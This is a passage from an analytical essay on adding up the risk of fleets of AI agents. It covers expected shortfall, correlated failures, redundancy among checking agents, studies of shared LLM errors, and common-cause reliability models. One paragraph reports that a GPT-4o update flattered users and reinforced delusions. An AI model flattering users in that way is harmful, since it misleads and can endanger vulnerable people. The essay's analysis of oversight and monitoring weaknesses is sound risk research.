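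The exact definition of expected shortfall matters for agents, because their failures are often yes-or-no events. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compare several definitions that agree when losses vary smoothly and disagree when they jump. Theirs, written for losses *L*, with *v* for the value at risk and *α* for the share of worst cases, is

expected shortfall = [average of *L* counted only where *L* > *v* + *v* × (*α* − probability that *L* > *v*)] / *α*.

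The term that starts with *v* makes the total probability of the worst cases exactly *α*. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the measure is subadditive for all losses with a finite average. A simpler definition, the average of all losses at or above the value at risk, is not subadditive. For an agent that fails in 0.8% of months, the value at risk is zero, so this definition averages over every month and gives 0.008. Adding that figure for 100 agents gives 0.8, but applying the definition to the independent fleet as a whole gives 3.2. An assessor who used this definition would understate the risk by adding, and might attribute the error to the addition instead of the definition.

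*Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) describes expected shortfall as the smallest coherent measure that is never below value at risk and depends only on the probabilities of the losses. Any other measure that meets these conditions, and so can safely be added, gives a figure at least as high.

### Why the correlation is not enough

The ceiling is 80 but the true value could be 4, and knowing the failure correlation narrows that gap only somewhat. For example, two more fleets could each have 1,000 agents, a 1% monthly chance of failure per agent, and a failure correlation of 0.1 between every pair of agents.

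In the mixed fleet, the agents behave like the lockstep fleet in one month out of ten, chosen at random, and like the independent fleet in the others, so all 1,000 agents fail at once in one month out of 1,000. The bad-month fleet virtually never fails all at once. In about one month out of 11, each agent has a 10.9% chance of failing, independently of the rest, and in the other months no agent fails.

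| Fleet of 1,000 agents | Average failures | Standard deviation | Value at risk (1%) | Expected shortfall (worst 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 3.1 | 18 | 19 |
| Mixed (correlation 0.1) | 10 | 31.6 | 18 | 117 |
| Bad-month (correlation 0.1) | 10 | 31.6 | 121 | 126 |
| Lockstep | 10 | 99.5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Sum of single-agent figures | 10 | 99.5 | 0 | 1,000 |

The zeros for value at risk depend on a convention, because an agent that fails in exactly 1% of months is at the threshold. Under the other common convention, both values would be 1,000.

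The mixed fleet has the same value at risk as the independent fleet, although it loses all its agents together about once in 83 years. The bad-month fleet has a far higher value at risk but would practically never lose 200 agents in one month. The mixed and bad-month fleets have the same average, standard deviation and correlation, so an assessor who knew only those numbers could not tell whether to prepare for 120 failures every few years or for 1,000 failures once in a lifetime.

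Financial firms have run into the same problem. Banking, securities and insurance supervisors interviewed firms for the Joint Forum's *Developments in Modelling Risk Aggregation* (2010). The report describes a growing consensus that ordinary correlation is a poor guide to how often extreme losses coincide. Few users of the firms' models believed that an event with a modelled probability of 0.1% a year would happen only once in 1,000 years.

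Expected shortfall has a floor too. Nagaraj and Lee consider a common shock that has a probability *q* and costs every agent *M*, on top of independent losses that average *μ* per agent. If *q* is no larger than *α*, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

*Mq*/*α* + *μ*

as the fleet grows. The mixed fleet behaves in much the same way. Its expected shortfall per agent is 1 for a single agent, 0.117 for 1,000 agents and never less than 0.109, which is still almost 11 times the expected loss. Buying more agents of the same kind spreads out the independent failures and does nothing about the month in which they all fail.

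### Harm that grows faster than the number of failures

The analysis so far counts each failure as one unit of loss, whatever else happens that month. But the argument against adding is that several hundred failures in one month can overwhelm the people who would otherwise take over, and the harm then grows faster than the number of failures.

Suppose the harm in a month is the square of the number of failures, so one failure does 1 unit of harm, ten do 100 and 1,000 do a million. An assessor who looks at one agent sees a 1% chance of 1 unit of harm and rates its expected harm at 0.01 units. The ratings for all 1,000 agents add up to 10 units.

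The average of a square is the variance plus the square of the average, so the true average for the independent fleet is 9.9 + 100, or about 110 units. At a correlation of 0.1 it is 999 + 100, or about 1,099, for both the mixed fleet and the bad-month fleet. For the lockstep fleet it is 10,000. The sum of the ratings is too low in every case, by a factor of 11 when the agents are independent and 110 when the correlation is 0.1.

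Here the sum understates the risk even when the failures are independent. The square of the number of failures counts each failing agent once and each ordered pair of failing agents once. The assessor has recorded the 10 units that come from individual agents. The other 100 or 1,089 come from pairs, and even careful ratings of individual agents would not have revealed them. The sum also understates the risk of any other harm for which failures do more damage together than separately. Correlation increases the error by making joint failures more common.

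Breuer and colleagues found the corresponding gap in the bankers' reasoning. They set it out as an argument with two premises:

1. Under a subadditive measure, the risk of the whole bank is at most the risk of its loans plus the risk of its trading portfolio.
2. Credit risk affects only the loans, and market risk affects only the trading portfolio.

Therefore the bank's total risk is at most its credit risk plus its market risk. The argument is valid, and the premise about subadditive measures is true by definition. But many positions depend on both kinds of risk at once. If a customer earns in one currency and has a loan in another, a change in the exchange rate can both increase the debt and make the customer less able to repay it.

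Breuer and colleagues' simplest example is a portfolio whose value is minus the product of two risk factors. If both factors rise from 1 to 2, the value falls from −1 to −4, a loss of 3. Raising only one factor to 2 produces a loss of 1, so the two separate losses add up to only 2. They call this malign interaction, and they show that the sum is guaranteed to be an upper limit on the combined loss only if the portfolio separates into two parts. In their simulated portfolio of loans in Swiss francs, treating the risks separately seriously understated the total risk.

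Interaction between risks doesn't always make their sum too low. Alessandri (2009) describes a model of a bank that holds its loans to maturity, in which credit risk and interest-rate risk affect each other strongly. Adding the capital for the two risks still gave an upper bound on the capital needed for both together. Whether interaction makes a sum too low depends on the particular losses.

For agents, the important premise is that each loss belongs to one agent. Examples are a wrong refund or a deleted file that someone must restore, at a cost that doesn't depend on what other agents did that day. The premise fails when agents draw on the same limited capacity to absorb mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee expect a deployment's risk to grow faster than its size once the agents' overseers have no time left and the areas the agents can damage overlap, so they drop the requirement that doubling a position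 doubles its risk.

Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, goes further and rejects subadditivity as a general principle. In one of his examples, bank A has risky investments but owes nothing to other banks, and bank B has borrowed heavily from them. If A suffers a large loss while the banks are separate, A fails but B still repays its lenders. If the two have merged, the same loss can bring down the merged bank and then the banks that lent to B. He also points out that regulators demand extra capital from banks whose failure would endanger the system, and such a bank could avoid this requirement by splitting up.

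The example is consistent with the proof that expected shortfall is subadditive, because the proof compares a total with its parts while the parts stay the same, and the merger changes what a given loss leads to. But the example does show that the theorem doesn't help if assessors measure the wrong thing. Rau-Bredow argues that banks must hold capital because their losses may harm others, and that this harm may not be proportional to the losses. Adding the expected shortfalls of 1,000 agents gives an upper limit on the number of units lost in the worst months, but not on the consequences of losing them.

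### Harm that grows more slowly, and harm with a threshold

Adding overstates the risk when the first failure does nearly all the damage, as when any of the 1,000 agents can leak the same secret. Suppose leaks cause 1 unit of harm in any month they occur, however many agents leak. Adding the agents' expected harms again gives 10 units a month, but the true figure can't be more than 1. It is almost exactly 1 for the independent fleet, in which at least one agent fails practically every month, and 0.01 for the lockstep fleet. The sum is too high by a factor of 10 for the independent fleet and 1,000 for the lockstep fleet, so correlation makes the fleet safer against this kind of harm.

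More correlation is not always worse, even for harms that only large joint failures can cause. A payment system that can operate without 100 of its agents, but not without 101, would practically never break down with the independent fleet. It would break down in 0.1% of months with the mixed fleet, 1% with the lockstep fleet and about 7% with the bad-month fleet. The lockstep fleet has ten times the correlation of the bad-month fleet but breaks the system far less often, because its failures are concentrated in fewer months, with more failures in each than it takes to break the system.

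### Agents that back each other up

Suppose three agents check every payment, and each misses 5% of the fraudulent ones. If any one of them can stop a payment, a fraud succeeds only when all three miss it. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If they always make the same errors, the chance is 5%, and the second and third agents provide no extra protection.

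Even weak correlation removes much of the benefit. If the agents all catch or all miss each fraud in a random tenth of cases, and err independently on the rest, their failure correlation is 0.1. The chance that all three miss a fraud is then 0.51%, about 41 times what it would be if all their errors were independent.

Now suppose the three agents do different jobs, each necessary to complete an order, and each agent fails 5% of the time. The order fails if at least one agent does. If failures are independent, the probability of this is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. With the same correlation of 0.1, it falls to 13.3%, and if the agents always fail together, it is 5%. Correlation reduces the risk here because fewer orders fail when the agents' failures coincide.

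The chance that at least one agent fails is at most the sum of the three probabilities, 15%, and is close to that if failures are rare and independent. The chance that all three fail is at most the lowest individual probability, 5%. For backup systems, multiplying the probabilities is a dangerous shortcut because it is correct only if failures are independent.

Joint failure is also hard to notice because the agents' agreement can look like corroboration, as the Gradient Institute points out. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question and are wrong 5% of the time. When all three agree, they are wrong about one time in 6,900 if their errors are independent. They are wrong one time in 170 if their errors have a correlation of 0.1 of the kind just described, and one time in 20 if they always err together. A supervisor who reviews only disagreements would never see these errors.

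### Adding versus assuming independence

Much of the disagreement about sums comes from confusing two calculations. The first adds the agents' tail figures, such as expected shortfall. This gives the right answer if all the agents have their worst months together, so it is cautious when losses are proportional to failures. The second calculates the fleet's tail from the same ratings as if the agents were independent. It gives a much lower figure and is unsafe when the agents share models.

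Nagaraj and Lee's simulations illustrate both errors. They calculate the reserve each agent needs to cover recoverable losses at the 99% level. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256, each agent needs $153 if the agents are independent and $782 if they share a base model. The fleet that shares a model therefore needs about $200,000 in total. Adding the single-agent reserves gives about $575,000, nearly three times what that fleet needs. Assuming independence gives about $39,000, a fifth of what it needs.

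Nagaraj and Lee write that a fleet on one base model deserves no credit for diversification, and they recommend charging it the plain sum. This seems too strict given their own figures, in which the agents on one model needed 65% less per agent than a single agent. The sum may still be a reasonable choice when nobody knows how strongly failures are correlated. But the recommendation is odd in a work about the systemic risk of shared models, if sums are supposed to hide that risk.

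People often assume independence without saying so, as when they multiply the failure rates of three safeguards or expect losses to even out over a large fleet of agents. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events.

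The argument against adding also gets some of its force from comparing different quantities. In the running example, the sum of ten units is the correct average even for the lockstep fleet, but it is the wrong figure to give a board that has asked how bad a month could get. Adding the expected shortfalls instead would give the board a figure of 1,000.

The table lists the direction of the error for each measure, assuming that the single-agent figures are accurate.

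| What the assessor wants to know | How the assessor combines the single-agent figures | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, if harm is proportional to failures | Add | None, under any dependence |
| Standard deviation of the loss | Add | Too high, except in lockstep |
| Variance of the loss | Add | Too low if failures are positively correlated |
| Value at risk | Add | Too low or too high |
| Expected shortfall, if harm is proportional to failures | Add | Never too low, and exact if the worst months coincide |
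| Expected shortfall, if harm is proportional to failures | Assume independence | Too low in the mixed, bad-month and lockstep fleets |
| Average harm, if failures do more damage together | Add | Too low, even for independent agents |
| Average harm, if failures do less damage together | Add | Too high |
| Chance that at least one agent fails | Add | Never too low |
| Chance that all backup agents fail | Multiply | Too low in lockstep and in the partly correlated example |

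The claim that summing understates systemic risk therefore needs a narrower argument than the one that started it:

1. Assessors rate each agent by the harm it does when it fails alone.
2. To judge the fleet, they add the expected harms.
3. Agents that fail together do more harm than the same agents failing at different times.

The sum therefore understates the fleet's expected harm. This is true even without shared causes of failure, but shared causes affect the size of the error. When harm is the square of the number of failures, a failure correlation of 0.1 makes the true average harm ten times as high as it would be for independent agents.

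## How often AI models fail together

The third step in the argument against adding up the agents' risks is that their failures share causes. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which many models answer the same questions, letting researchers compare their mistakes one by one. In these tests, models' mistakes overlap far more than random errors would. The tests show less clearly how much changing providers helps, and none gives the failure correlation that a fleet owner would need.

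The studies also measure overlap in different ways. Some count how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Others calculate the correlation between the models' full records of right and wrong answers, which is the failure correlation for test questions. Two models that rarely miss the same question but always give the same wrong answer when they do would score 100% on the first measure and low on the second.

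### The same wrong answers

The largest comparison, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, the matching rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

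Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models matched more often in their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that high accuracy alone cannot inflate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so the measure subtracts agreement of this kind:

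*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% by chance. They would both be right on 64% and pick the same wrong option on 1.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, *κ* is 0.42. (The published version uses the probability a model gives to each option, not just its final choice.)

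Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. *κ* was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions made the models only slightly more similar, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but Goel and colleagues did not establish a cause.

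Some of the shared mistakes may be correct answers marked wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors in the answer keys of widely used tests, including MMLU-Pro, one of the two that Goel and colleagues used. If two models both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, they count as making the same mistake. If 2% of a test's keys are wrong, those questions make up about 5% of the recorded mistakes of a model that scores 60%, but about 20% for a model that scores 90%. Wrong keys could therefore make better models look more alike than they are.

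*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that required a numerical estimate. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 by the measures least sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

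*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that how much agreement is too much depends on what one expects of independent models, and on which models and questions are compared. The 33% baseline for Helm applies only if all three wrong options are equally tempting. If one of them attracted 70% of wrong answers and the other two 15% each, models that chose independently would match 53.5% of the time when both were wrong, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed.

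Two agents that fall for the same trap fail together, whether the trap is tempting in itself or the agents share a flaw from training. The cause therefore matters less for the owner of a fleet than for a theory of why models are alike. It still affects the choice of remedy, because a different model may also fall for a tempting trap.

### What more opinions are worth

When agents check one another's work, a useful figure is the number of independent models that would be worth as much as the group. For *n* models with an average failure correlation *ρ*, it is

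*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The effective number of models in a group is the number of independent models whose average error would vary as much as the group's. It cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, for the same reason that the variance of the failing share of a large fleet cannot fall below a minimum.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those 51 pairs, all nine gave the same wrong answer, so a supervisor would have seen no disagreement.

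Kohli tested whether question difficulty explained why the panel's majority vote was less accurate than a vote of independent models would be. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed on each question, explained 7% of the gap when questions were divided into three levels and 13.5% when they were divided into ten. Models may find different questions hard than people do, so the true share could be larger.

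Other studies found both weaker and stronger correlations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models that judged other systems' answers. They found a stronger dependence among the most accurate models, including models from different providers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models.

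Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events from the prediction site Metaculus whose outcomes were already clear. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, but the correlation was 0.78 after excluding the 27% of events where this seemed likely.

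Part of this high figure comes from how the correlation is calculated, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, even though they had not misjudged any particular event in the same way. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from other research and may not be comparable.

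| Source | Group | Average correlation | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | Nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | Ten different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | Ten copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
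| Spiro | Three models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Majority voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

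In the study by Manrique and colleagues, a majority vote of 15 models was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the models' average of 74.6%, and only four of the models did better than the vote. The study's conclusion that majority voting does not help is therefore true only in comparison with the best models. Still, if models with the same average accuracy had made independent errors, their vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Flaws in the test also caused some of the shared errors. Two of the hardest questions required a document that the models did not have, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)".

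### Rare failures in programs

Errors in these tests are common. Kohli's models, for example, were wrong about a third of the time, whereas a deployed agent might fail seriously in 1% of months. Better evidence on rare failures comes from a repeat of a 1986 software engineering experiment, in which Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without talking to each other, then ran every program on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. This weakened the case for N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs and takes a majority vote, because its reliability depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

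Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave AI agents the original specification for a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 trial inputs. Of these, 27 made no mistakes on a million further inputs. The other 21 failed at least once, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs, or about 1%.

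At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. This comparison understates the overlap, because about three quarters of the expected coincidences involve the worst program. Among the 21 programs that ever failed, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if 16 of the 21 programs had identical sets of failures, so failures within this group are as closely linked as in the lockstep fleet.

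Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But more than half of the single programs never failed, so here too the best programs did better than the average group. The experiment used only one specification, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program.

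*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, which is evidence against the idea that better models always fail more alike. Repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs. That finding is more relevant to a company that runs many copies of one agent.

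### What a change of provider achieves

The two studies that tested the effect of a shared provider appear to disagree about whether buying models from several companies makes their failures less correlated.

Kim and colleagues estimated how a pair's matching rate depended on the models' accuracy and developer. Sharing a developer raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and by 2.2 points on Helm. Among the Hugging Face models, whose base architectures are public, sharing an architecture raised it by another 7.6 points. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared developer was small and not statistically significant.

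*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* compared its seven models' trading decisions pair by pair. The correlation between two models' decisions rose with the models' general capability, while sharing a provider had no significant effect. The paper concludes that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlation.

Sample size explains most of the conflict. The paper lists eight models for its experiments, two from each of four companies. Any seven of them form 21 pairs, and only three of those pairs share a provider. Three pairs are too few to detect an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found by comparing thousands, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that the provider doesn't matter.

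Both studies find that the matching rate rises with capability. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a matching rate 13.5 points higher than two average models, about six times the effect of a shared developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared developer did.

Manrique and colleagues also report that models group by capability rather than by provider. In their data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they counted all matching answers, including correct ones, and two accurate models share many correct answers even if their mistakes have nothing in common. *κ* removes this distortion, but their measure does not, so the grouping is weak evidence about which models fail together.

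Using models from several providers makes their failures less correlated, but not independent. In the prediction-market study, replacing ten copies of one model with ten different models would raise the effective number of independent models from 1.4 to 2.2. In the programming experiment, 65% of failing pairs from the same agent system failed on identical inputs, compared with 55% of failing pairs from different systems.

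A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how correlated failures could affect people outside the companies that use the models. In it, 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Exclusion was somewhat more common when employers used models from one company, or only the latest models, and it rose most when every employer used the same model.

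The simulation also shows a drawback of choosing models for diversity. Employers competing for the same applicants hired the best ones most reliably when they used the latest models, even though those models were more correlated with each other than randomly selected ones. If an owner adds a weak model to a fleet only because it is different, the loss in accuracy may outweigh the gain in independence.

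*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a system is, and recommends comparing how the models behave. In an extreme case that Kim and colleagues found on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a connection between them.

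An owner can run the candidate models on tasks like the fleet's and compare their failures. For important checks, the Gradient Institute recommends using different kinds of methods, such as human review and fixed rules. It also suggests treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar case as a possible warning sign.

The choice is especially important when one model reviews another. Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions. Such a reviewer is most lenient toward models that share its mistakes, and an independent check would be most useful for those models.

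### From test questions to a fleet's failures

An owner cannot predict how many agents will fail in the same month from shared test mistakes alone, even if those are measured perfectly. Every model in a test gets every question, but deployed agents work on different tasks at different times. A common weakness makes them fail in the same month only if they encounter its trigger in that month.

Suppose all 1,000 agents in the running example mishandle the same unusual kind of invoice. Their errors would have a correlation of 1 on a test that included such invoices. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of receiving one in a given month, the fleet behaves like the independent fleet, with about ten failures a month. If a large supplier instead sends one to every agent in the same month, once every 100 months on average, the same agents with the same weakness behave like the lockstep fleet.

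The misleading commentary in the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* was a shared trigger of this kind. Every agent read that the stock's stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. With neutral commentary, every order from the language models moved the price towards its true value.

When only language models traded, the share of orders in the right direction dropped to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. Because each market used copies of one model, the experiment does not show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the commentary better. The markets were also simple, with one asset whose true value the experimenters had set.

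Tests can also understate how correlated failures are. Kohli's correlation of 0.39 is for errors that happen about a third of the time. If it also applied to two agents that each have a 1% chance of failing, they would fail together about 40 times as often as independent agents. But it may not apply, and the true chance of a joint failure could be anything from 0 to 1%. In the programming experiment, where failures were rare, most pairs of failing programs had a correlation of exactly 1, and many of the others had no correlation.

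Even within a single test, the average correlation between pairs of models is a poor guide to how often the whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on two sets of questions. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in the first set and 6 of 200 in the second. A standard calculation from the average pairwise correlation predicts fewer shared failures. The paper first estimated that this prediction was too low by a factor of 6 to 30, but a better calibration reduced the factor to about 2.5 for one set of mathematics questions. The gap remained when the comparison was limited to one model from each provider. Some of the 22 questions that every model missed may have had wrong answer keys, since a wrong key marks correct answers as wrong.

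Finally, whether a wrong answer causes harm depends on the agent's tools and permissions, and on whether someone catches the mistake in time. Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in all of these. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that multiple-choice tests give only a limited view of what models can do. On the law benchmark, for example, the models scored up to 0.905 on multiple-choice questions but no higher than 0.45 for factual correctness when they had to write their own answers.

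### Dependencies of agents in use

Tests of this kind leave out some causes of joint failure, such as an outage, a bad update or a security flaw in software that many agents use. These could affect many agents at once because a few companies supply most of the market. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, so at least one of them must supply more than a quarter of the total. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on, so an outage across one cloud region could stop agents that use different models.

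One company's decision can change many systems at once. In 2025, OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o more agreeable, and many users found that the new version flattered them and even reinforced delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later. If a system built on GPT-4o had been rated before the update, the rating would have described a model that behaved differently. Retiring a popular model can have a similar effect, because many businesses then have to switch models at the same time.

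Flaws in agent platforms are another shared cause of failure. Researchers discovered a vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, that could have leaked confidential customer records. It affected every agent on the platform, regardless of the agent's own rating. Researchers have also found weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and ways to attack widely used AI coding tools.

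These cases show that the dependencies exist, but not that they often lead to disasters. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, security researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them on a large scale. Attacks that could work against nearly all agents existed only as proofs of concept, and none had caused a major loss. However, a short record without a catastrophe is only weak reassurance, because even the lockstep fleet goes 99 months out of 100 without a failure.

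The paper also gives reasons why a fault at one provider need not stop every agent that depends on it:

- Most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider ready.
- Each provider offers several families of models, such as fast lightweight ones and slower ones that reason for longer, and these fail in different ways.
- Companies fix flaws quickly and rebuild much of the underlying technology every few months, so hidden weaknesses have less time to build up.

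The lead author works for a company that develops a certification standard for AI agents, so has a commercial interest in the subject, though these points make the risk look smaller. The paper gives no figures for how many backups would work in an emergency. A backup is most useful in an outage, when the first model stops and the second does not. It gives less protection against a shared mistake, because the first model appears to be working and nothing prompts the switch. Switching models also changes the agent, so the owner needs to have tested it with the backup model too. If many customers switch at once, the second provider may not have enough capacity, so the paper calls for standard ways to spread demand among providers.

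One advantage of a shared dependency is that a single repair can fix every agent that relies on it. OpenAI, for example, reversed its update for all users at once. Suppose a flaw in a shared model disables 1,000 agents for a day before the provider fixes it. The fleet loses 1,000 agent-days of work. If each agent instead had its own unrelated flaw that took 15 days to find and repair, the fleet would lose 15,000 agent-days. If only total downtime matters, the shared model is the better choice in this example. But if a payment system cannot run without most of its agents, one day with all of them stopped may be worse than longer outages at different times.

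## Models with one common cause, and their record in finance

An owner who can't measure the joint distribution of a fleet's failures can assume a simple one. Nuclear engineers and bankers have done this for decades, and in their simplest models all joint failures come from a single common cause. Such a model needs only one number beyond the single-agent ratings, so it is the simplest correction to adding those ratings up.

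### The beta factor

The engineer K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor in 1975. It is perhaps still the most widely used model of its kind, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university teaching slides. The model divides a component's failure rate *λ* into two parts:

*λ* = (1 − *β*)*λ* + *βλ*.

The first part covers failures of one component alone, and the second covers failures from a cause that makes every component fail at once. *β* is therefore the fraction of a component's failures that all the others share.

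Take the three agents that check every payment and each miss 5% of the fraudulent ones. If *β* is 0.2, a common cause defeats all three in 0.2 × 5% = 1% of cases, and each agent misses about another 4% by itself. The chance that all three miss a fraud is then

0.01 + 0.04³ ≈ 1.01%,

about 80 times the 0.0125% for independent agents. Almost all of it comes from the common cause. With two agents the chance would be 1.16%, so the third agent helps a little, but no number of further agents can bring it below 1%.

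Changing the voting rule doesn't help either. Rausand and Lundteigen compare two safety systems whose components fail at rate *λ* and go unrepaired until the next test, after a time *τ*. One system has two components and needs one to work. The other has three and needs two. The average chance that the system is down when someone needs it is about

[(1 − *β*)*λτ*]²/3 + *βλτ*/2 for the first system, and

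[(1 − *β*)*λτ*]² + *βλτ*/2 for the second.

If *λτ* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.2, these come to 1.2% and 1.6%, and the common cause contributes 1 percentage point to each. The last term is the same in both because the model assumes that a common cause always disables every component, which is a harsh assumption for a large fleet. With *β* at 0.1, the running example would lose all 1,000 agents about once in 1,000 months, much like the mixed fleet. In the milder binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, shocks arrive at random and each component then fails independently with a fixed probability. The bad-month fleet follows this pattern.

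Engineers choose *β* using expert judgement, checklists or data. A checklist that Humphreys published in 1987 grades a design on eight points, such as physical separation, similarity, training and testing. It gives a *β* of 30% if every grade is the worst and 0.1% if every grade is the best. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions. It gives a *β* between 0.5% and 5% for the parts that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the parts that act, such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the questions are ambiguous, that the scores are unexplained, and that fixing one or a few weaknesses may leave *β* unchanged.

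Nuclear operators can check such judgements against experience. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on 15 years of reported equipment failures. Owners of AI agents have little comparable data. Checklists designed for hardware also suit AI agents poorly, since copies of a program can share a flaw however far apart they run. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the method to software in digital control systems and stress that assessors must identify attributes specific to software.

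Even without a reliable value for *β*, an owner can use Rausand and Lundteigen's distinction between a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic reason for the failure, such as a flaw in a specification. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to that cause, such as shared software, staff or procedures. For the bank whose five fraud detectors all misread one phrasing, the blind spot is the root cause and the shared base model is the coupling factor. Removing a root cause prevents both isolated and joint failures, while removing a coupling factor prevents only joint failures and so leaves each agent's own rating unchanged.

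### One common factor

The beta factor model allows only two kinds of month, with or without the common cause. Conditions usually vary by degrees, and a standard model of bank lending allows for this. In the version in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002), a borrower defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the loan falls due. The value of every borrower's assets depends partly on one shared influence, such as the state of the economy.

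For agents, the shared influence could be how difficult a month is for the base model they all use. Each agent has a hidden variable *X*, which follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The agent fails if *X* drops below a threshold *c*. For a 1% chance of failure, *c* is −2.326. The hidden variable has two ingredients:

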